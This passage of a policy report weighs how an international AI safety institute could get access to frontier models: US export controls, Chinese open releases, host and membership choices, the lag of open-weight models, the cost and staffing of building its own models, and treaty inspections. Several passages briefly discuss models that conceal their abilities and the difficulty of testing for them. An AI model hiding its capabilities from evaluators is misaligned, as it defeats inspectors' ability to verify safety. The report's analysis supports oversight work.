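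This is the most useful of the criticisms for a central institute. If the institute knew the criteria, it could design its security to meet them and have it independently checked. If the criteria are secret, it can only try to stay on good terms with the US government, which may require more than good security. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. An institute with dozens of member states could hardly promise to align with the interests of one country.

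### China as a home government

Little is known about how China would treat a request from an international institute. It is unclear what permission a Chinese developer would need before showing foreigners an unreleased model, or how freely its researchers could travel to an institute abroad or collaborate with it. An institute should not take this uncertainty to mean that access is allowed. Anthropic apparently needed Washington's approval for Mythos before any known export control applied to it, and Beijing could make similar demands informally.

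The effect of China's open releases is clearer. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. A central institute in any country could download such models and inspect their weights without asking either government, and neither could take back copies the institute already had.

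Open releases don't give researchers the training data, early checkpoints or the models a company uses only internally. The institute would need the developer's consent for those, and perhaps the Chinese government's. It might therefore understand the inner workings of Chinese models better than those of American ones, while knowing very little about how Chinese developers train and use them. It also could not rely on new releases, because a developer may keep its next model private or its government may tell it to.

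RUSI expects American restrictions to make Chinese models more attractive to countries that fear losing access to American ones. This would increase demand for an independent body to examine the Chinese models. It would also give China a reason to tolerate examinations, since a good result would reassure foreign users. But that reason applies mainly to models that Chinese companies want to sell or distribute abroad, and much less to any they keep for themselves or the state.

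### Choosing a host and members

The table shows which models each of four arrangements could plausibly get access to. The entries are judgments based largely on the Mythos case, in which American organisations regained access first, Britain followed and the EU came last.

| Arrangement | American developers' closed models | Chinese developers' models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led, on American soil | Early access is plausible, with a licence for foreign staff | Published weights | One government could control access and results |
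| Allied, hosted in Britain or the EU, with the US as a member | Access is plausible, but later than for American bodies | Published weights | Access depends on relations with Washington |
| Neutral host, with neither the US nor China as a member | Mostly after public release | Published weights; anything more is uncertain | Neither home government has much reason to help |
| Both the US and China as members | Early access is unlikely | Published weights; perhaps more by agreement | Each would fear leaks to the other |

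A US-led institute would probably get the newest American models soonest. Its founders could incorporate it in the United States so that it did not count as foreign, although most of its staff still would. Other governments would have to accept that Washington could cut off their researchers or restrict what they took home. They would also remember that the American testing agency stopped publishing its results in 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists American leadership in AI and better cyber defence among the aims of the June order. An international institute would serve the aim of better cyber defence, but it could conflict with the aim of American leadership if its research helped foreign competitors.

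An allied institute would be more acceptable to European members, but AISI's failure to get Mythos 5.1 shows that allies don't always get access. An institute could have a better chance if the US joined as a founding member and agreed in the treaty to license the staff. The US would probably want something in return, such as a say in vetting or a veto over new members. A veto might be worth accepting in exchange for guaranteed access, but not for a general promise to cooperate.

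A site in Switzerland would be close to CERN and might attract researchers who would not want to work in the US or China, but neutrality alone would not give the institute access to closed models. The EU has a huge market and can fine developers, and it still needed months to get one agency access to one model. A neutral country has less to offer in a negotiation. If the US joined a Swiss institute and licensed its staff, the institute would have much the same access as one in London. Membership therefore matters more than location, though the host's laws still affect visas, vetting and how easily a foreign government can put pressure on the staff.

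An institute with both the US and China as members would produce the most politically valuable findings, because each government would have less reason to dismiss them as the other's propaganda. It would also have the most trouble getting access to companies' models. Showing controlled American technology to a Chinese colleague counts as an export to China, one of the countries named in the rule that Commerce cited in June. Chinese officials might also worry about showing Chinese technology to an American colleague.

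The two countries could still do useful work together without sharing closed models. They could design tests jointly, try them on models that anyone can download, and then have a separate team in each country run them on that country's closed models. Each team would report only the results its government had cleared. This would divide the institute's researchers, as secrecy between developers does, and each side would have to trust the other to run the tests honestly. But both governments would at least learn whether the same test worked on models they could not show each other.

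An institute could also combine the arrangements. Most of its staff could work on methods and published models at a site open to every member, while smaller licensed teams studied closed models in the developers' home countries. A new American order would then interrupt the licensed teams' work but leave most of the institute running. Researchers at the open site would have less access, which might make it hard to recruit senior people there. Whichever arrangement it chooses, the institute should negotiate the licences before choosing a site or hiring researchers, because it will have more to bargain with while the US still wants to influence where the institute goes and who joins.

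European interest in a formal agreement was growing at the end of the year. On 1 December, several EU ministers called for more international cooperation on controlling AI, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to be united in promoting an international agreement, and his government had proposed requiring frontier laboratories to have independent evaluators inside them. France's digital minister rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter only for other regions.

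Anthropic had just announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems underlying two new encryption standards. European governments have an interest in examining such models before release, and evaluators inside the company could do so. But any agreement to send evaluators would also need to settle export licensing. Otherwise, another order like that of 12 June could bar every European evaluator from the models on the day it arrived.

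## Doing without developers' models: open weights and public model-building

An institute that cannot count on permission from developers and their governments can study open-weight models, which anyone may download, or train frontier models of its own. Open-weight models are free and available now, but the companies that release them reveal little about how they made them. If the institute trained its own models, it would know how they were made, but it would need tens of billions of euros.

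### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

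The lag is the age of the closed model that an open model has caught up with. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same idea to a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had a score of 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not mean that open models will reach that score in another 3.4 months.

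Open models are further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture. These figures compare released models, so the lag behind models that companies use only internally is longer. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a four-month lag between released models becomes a seven-month lag.

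For research on methods, even seven months would hardly matter, since the auditing games described earlier used older models. A central institute with its own data centre could also build interpretability tools for the largest open models, which few universities can afford to study closely.

### Full access, little information

A downloaded model gives researchers more freedom and time than any developer offers. The institute's researchers could read and change its activations, fine-tune it, plant faults in it and work on it for years. They could publish everything, and no company could cap their usage or take the model back. This access is enough to develop interpretability methods, study how models conceal abilities and measure how easily someone can remove a safeguard.

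They would know much less about how the developer made the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases include the weights but not the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders cannot retrain the model from scratch. They can find that it flatters its users, and perhaps identify the activations involved, but they cannot search the training data for the examples that taught it to do so.

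A government also cannot use open weights to determine whether a particular closed product is safe. Such a product consists of a model, a system prompt, classifiers and often other software, and any of these parts can cause a fault. Tests on another company's open model may suggest what to look for, but someone still has to test the product itself.

It is less clear whether findings on open models hold for closed ones. In the experiments described earlier, the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found on small open models also worked on larger open ones, but the agents that corrected a closed Claude model tested their solutions directly on it. Their success suggests that the research procedure also works on closed models, but it is not evidence that a remedy found on an open model will work on a closed one unchanged.

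Brundage notes that interpretability researchers work either on open models a little behind the frontier or inside companies on the newest ones. Company staff are therefore best placed to compare results on open and closed models, but they are not obliged to publish what they find. The institute could make the comparison easier by giving a developer the code for a method that works on open models and asking only for the method's score on a closed one. The score would reveal almost nothing about the closed model, so the developer would have little reason to refuse, apart from the staff time.

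### If companies stop publishing weights

Open releases may not continue. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the most advanced closed models have reportedly crossed thresholds at which their developers must protect the weights with strong security. It expects that as open models approach those thresholds, national security agencies will press companies not to release them. Companies could also stop for commercial reasons. Because many of the leading open models are Chinese, a change of policy in Beijing might end much of the supply.

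If developers stopped releasing open weights, the institute would keep every model it had downloaded, but those models would soon be out of date. If closed models continued to improve, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months in a year. Researchers could continue working on basic methods for some time, but they could not study abilities that only newer models have.

There are good safety reasons to stop some releases. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it at little cost. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage. An institute that depended on open weights would benefit from releases that its own researchers might consider dangerous.

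Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Somebody would have to check that evidence, and the institute could offer to do it. It would then see open models before the public did, and a developer planning to publish the weights within weeks would have little reason to keep them from the institute. This seems a promising route to early access, although it would not cover models that a company meant to keep closed.

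Whether developers keep releasing open models also affects the case for a public institute building its own. In its first paper on the subject, from 2024, the Centre for Future Generations argues that if open models keep up with the frontier, the institute should mostly build on them instead of duplicating the work. If they become too dangerous to publish, it should develop the next generation of closed models itself. On this reasoning, the institute would need to develop frontier models, the most expensive part of the plan, mainly if open ones were no longer available.

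### Three plans for building models

The Centre's plan for Europe is the most detailed. It calls for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips, at no more than five sites. The 2024 paper estimated the cost over three years as follows.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
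| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The Centre rounds the total to €30–35 billion. The energy figure looks too high. The paper assumes 470 megawatts of equipment at 80% use, a quarter more for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives about €0.9 billion. But the difference is small compared with the cost of the chips.

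The Centre for Future Generations divides the work into two tracks. Programme directors would fund open research at universities and companies for five to seven years at a time, with the freedom that ARPA, the American defence research agency, gives its directors. In-house teams at a secure site would do sensitive work and train large models. Political representatives of the member countries would set the strategy but stay out of daily decisions, and two boards of independent experts would advise them. The Centre is prepared for most programmes to fail, and thinks success in one in ten could justify the whole effort.

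The Oxford blueprint is for what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with considerable talent and computing power that are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. These countries would share a few core facilities, pool their data and computers, and license the resulting models among themselves. The members would decide the legal form and total budget.

Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, wants to merge existing projects in four steps. Companies and governments would first design chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable state spies. They would then cooperate on safety research, testing one another's models and agreeing on rules for making them more powerful. The third step, which he calls the most dangerous, would be to pool their computers and secrets to build systems well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute the benefits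 around the world.

| Plan | Participants | Models | Security of the most sensitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| European institute | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Its own, mainly using methods that companies neglect | Levels 3 to 4 on RAND's five-level scale |
| Partnership of bridge powers | Mid-sized economies with strong AI research | Its own, at or near the frontier | Not specified |
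| Merged project | A growing group of companies and countries | Those of the companies that join | Level 5 |

An institute that builds frontier models has to guard them as a developer does. Security level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the best-equipped state agencies. The institute would also have to refuse many requests for access to its models, possibly including requests from member governments that could not protect the models.

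### What the money would buy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative projects the cost of the leading training run and the leading computing cluster by extending past trends. It starts from estimates for xAI's Grok models and assumes that the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold each year and the cost of a cluster grows 1.9-fold.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
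| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The cluster figures cover chips, servers and networking. The European plan sets aside €18 billion (a little over $20 billion) for chips and the connections between them, roughly enough, on these projections, to pay for the leading cluster of 2028.

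The projections may be much too low, though. The blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times its own figure, and that another forecast puts the cost of a single cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. The projections also leave out the salaries of the people who design the models, and the failed runs and experiments a company pays for between models.

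Companies spend far more on AI than the European institute would. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the blueprint, and spending has grown since. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion that year, according to the Centre for Future Generations, more than twice the European institute's budget for three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of this money pays for computers that serve customers, and an institute would have far fewer users. But customers also bring in revenue that pays for the next model. The institute would have to ask its members for more money, and soon, because AI chips last an average of four years, by the Centre's estimate.

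The European budget could therefore probably pay for one model near the frontier, if the institute had the right people. It is much less likely to keep the institute there. The €31.5 billion would be enough for that only if the institute discovered better methods than the developers' or the developers slowed down.

### Two kinds of scarce people

A model-builder needs both safety researchers and engineers who can run enormous computing clusters, prepare data and make models more capable. Developers compete for both groups. Computing power alone does not make up for a shortage of these people. The Oxford blueprint observes that Meta appeared to struggle to reach the frontier despite having abundant computers and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

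The Centre plans for 3,000 staff. Top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, by the earlier estimate, though many of the Centre's planned staff would not be researchers. The Centre wants at least a quarter of spending on staff and computing to go to foundational research, which includes interpretability and systems with mathematical guarantees. If a quarter of the staff did this work, they would number 750, more than the 620 full-time equivalents in the entire technical safety field by the 2025 estimate. The institute would have to train most of them itself or bring them in from other sciences.

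The budget allows an average of €500,000 a year for each member of staff, about three times AISI's maximum salary for anyone below its senior leaders. This would attract many people from universities, but it is well below the multimillion-dollar packages at developers. Paying only 500 people $2 million each would use more than half of the staff budget. Some posts would be especially hard to fill. According to the 2024 paper, the head of infrastructure will probably have to come from a large technology company, because hardly anyone else has built such clusters.

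As a Joint Undertaking, the new institute could at least offer competitive pay, because it could set its own employment conditions. But EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, has the same legal form and chose restrictive hiring rules and nationality requirements. In 2023 it added only 21 people, bringing its total to 36, and blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrative staff to recruit them. The Centre wants the institute to avoid such rules and let its executive director choose the leadership team. Member governments would have to accept this, which may be difficult if the director hires mostly foreigners and pays them several times a minister's salary.

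The Oxford blueprint is more hopeful. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one, and the blueprint suggests that governments could "call home" many of them. This is weak evidence, because the count includes people who left long ago and doesn't measure willingness to move, and citations reflect older work more than the ability to train a frontier model today.

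Owning the models would make recruitment easier in one respect, because researchers would not have to wait for a developer's permission. The Centre argues that academics have joined companies largely to test ideas on a scale that universities cannot afford. In the earlier formula, access to the institute's own models would raise v, the value of a researcher's work there. Hiring capability engineers would also harm developers' safety research less than hiring their safety staff would, and might slow the developers slightly.

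But safety researchers at the institute would then have to compete with its engineers for chips, as they do at companies. The 2024 paper says OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, the computing power it had publicly promised, because other work seemed more urgent. A public institute under pressure to produce a European rival to ChatGPT could easily do the same. The Centre reserves a quarter of the resources for foundational research because it fears that they would otherwise go to projects with quick results.

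### Staying behind, or joining the race

Critics expect a new public laboratory to remain generations behind the leading companies unless those companies pause. The Centre partly agrees. It argued in a 2024 paper that the EU should not try to beat American companies at their own methods, because those companies have years of secret improvements and better computers. It proposed making several bets on neglected approaches instead, such as systems that behave safely by design. If the bets failed, it said, Europe could rent out the computers.

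The Centre took encouragement from DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier in early 2025 with relatively few resources. The Oxford blueprint uses the same example and adds that a partnership would be worthwhile even if its model were slightly weaker than the leading ones, because it would still reduce members' dependence on foreign companies, strengthen their position in negotiations and give their researchers experience.

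These are good answers if the aim is economic independence, but they are less convincing as a solution to the access problem. If the institute's model trailed the frontier by a year, its researchers could download a better one for free as long as open releases continued. If the institute discovered a safer kind of AI, the discovery would protect the public only if developers adopted it. They would probably do so only if it worked about as well as their own methods or the law required it.

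The main research benefit of training a model is complete knowledge of its training, which open weights don't provide. The institute would have the data and every checkpoint, and could repeat a stage of training to see what caused a fault. Much of this work doesn't need the largest model. A training run a hundredth as expensive as the leading run of 2025 would cost about $5 million, so the institute could do 20 for $100 million. It would still have to check whether its results held for larger models, but it could learn a great deal about how faults arise before anyone committed €30 billion.

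Another objection is that a public laboratory would add one more competitor to a race that already makes companies careless. The Centre hopes its safety rules would set an example and start a "race to the top". Oxford hopes that competition for researchers who want to work responsibly would have the same effect. Yet the Oxford blueprint promises member governments greater military and economic strength, and those that join for these reasons may not want to slow down for safety.

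Brundage would avoid this by merging competitors into one project instead of adding another. A project far ahead of everyone else could take its time when a safety problem arose. He suggests that companies might join to avoid strict regulation or nationalisation, and that governments might join to reduce the threat from one another's military AI. He admits that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy, and that the project would make matters much worse if a few people gained control of it. His remedies include requiring wide approval for the most important decisions and leaving some of them to people chosen at random.

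Brundage also says the main obstacle to the idea is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Even with such a plan, the access problem would come up early, because in his second step outside scientists would study the interpretability of the most capable models, through special APIs or on site, before the companies had merged their work. Companies willing to allow such access could also give a central institute most of what it needs without merging.

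### Inspectors before researchers

Some advocates of an AI treaty think all these plans are a distraction. They argue that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, since more research won't restrain a company that is free to ignore it. In their view, a catch-up laboratory is politically realistic but would do little for safety. They think merging the leading companies during a pause would do more, though they consider it unlikely to happen. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no AI system may cross, then set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to check compliance.

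Governments have reached agreements before and settled the technical details later. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals followed a more general convention, and governments tightened its controls as the science improved. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every threshold. In the AI industry, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both called for something like the IAEA.

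The argument is strongest where the facts are already clear. Nobody needs another experiment to know that a company should not release a model that helps people make biological weapons. But an inspector has to find out whether a particular model can do that, and current methods may not be good enough. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a team that could examine and fine-tune five models still misclassified three of them. A company accused of crossing a red line could dispute the result of such a test, and a dangerous model might pass it.

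Inspectors would also need access, and how much would depend on what the treaty limited.

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors would examine | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Chips, data centres, electricity use and records of training runs | Little or none |
| Dangerous abilities | The model without safeguards, and with fine-tuning if it may be hiding abilities | AL1 or AL2 |
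| Risky uses inside a company | The model's permissions, records of its actions and the staff who use it | Black-box access from training onwards, plus internal information |

A limit on computing power would largely avoid the access problem. Inspectors could count chips without seeing any weights, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium without learning how to design a reactor. Brundage suggests building location trackers and tamper-proof identification numbers into chips, which would make the chips easier to count. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with the same number of chips.

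Red lines on abilities or internal use would require much the same access that a research institute wants. A treaty could make that access a legal right, so that inspectors would not depend on a company's goodwill, and could require governments to license foreign inspectors in advance. Inspectors would then be in a much better position than AISI or METR. But the United States and China would have to agree, and the American export order of June 2026 suggests that Washington might be reluctant. Brundage thinks outsiders still need better ways to verify a system's safety without compromising its security.

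An inspection body would compete for the same testers as a research institute, and its staff might have to keep even more of what they learned secret. Developers would be as wary of inspectors as they are of regulators. The 2024 paper by the Centre for Future Generations proposes a unit to assess risks and receive incident reports, which would be independent of regulators so that companies had less reason to hide incidents. By the same reasoning, it would be better to keep researchers and inspectors in separate organisations, with the researchers publishing test methods that the inspectors could use.

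Those methods will take longer to develop than ways to count chips. If governments agreed on a treaty soon, inspectors could start checking data centres well before they had a reliable test for a model that hides what it can do.
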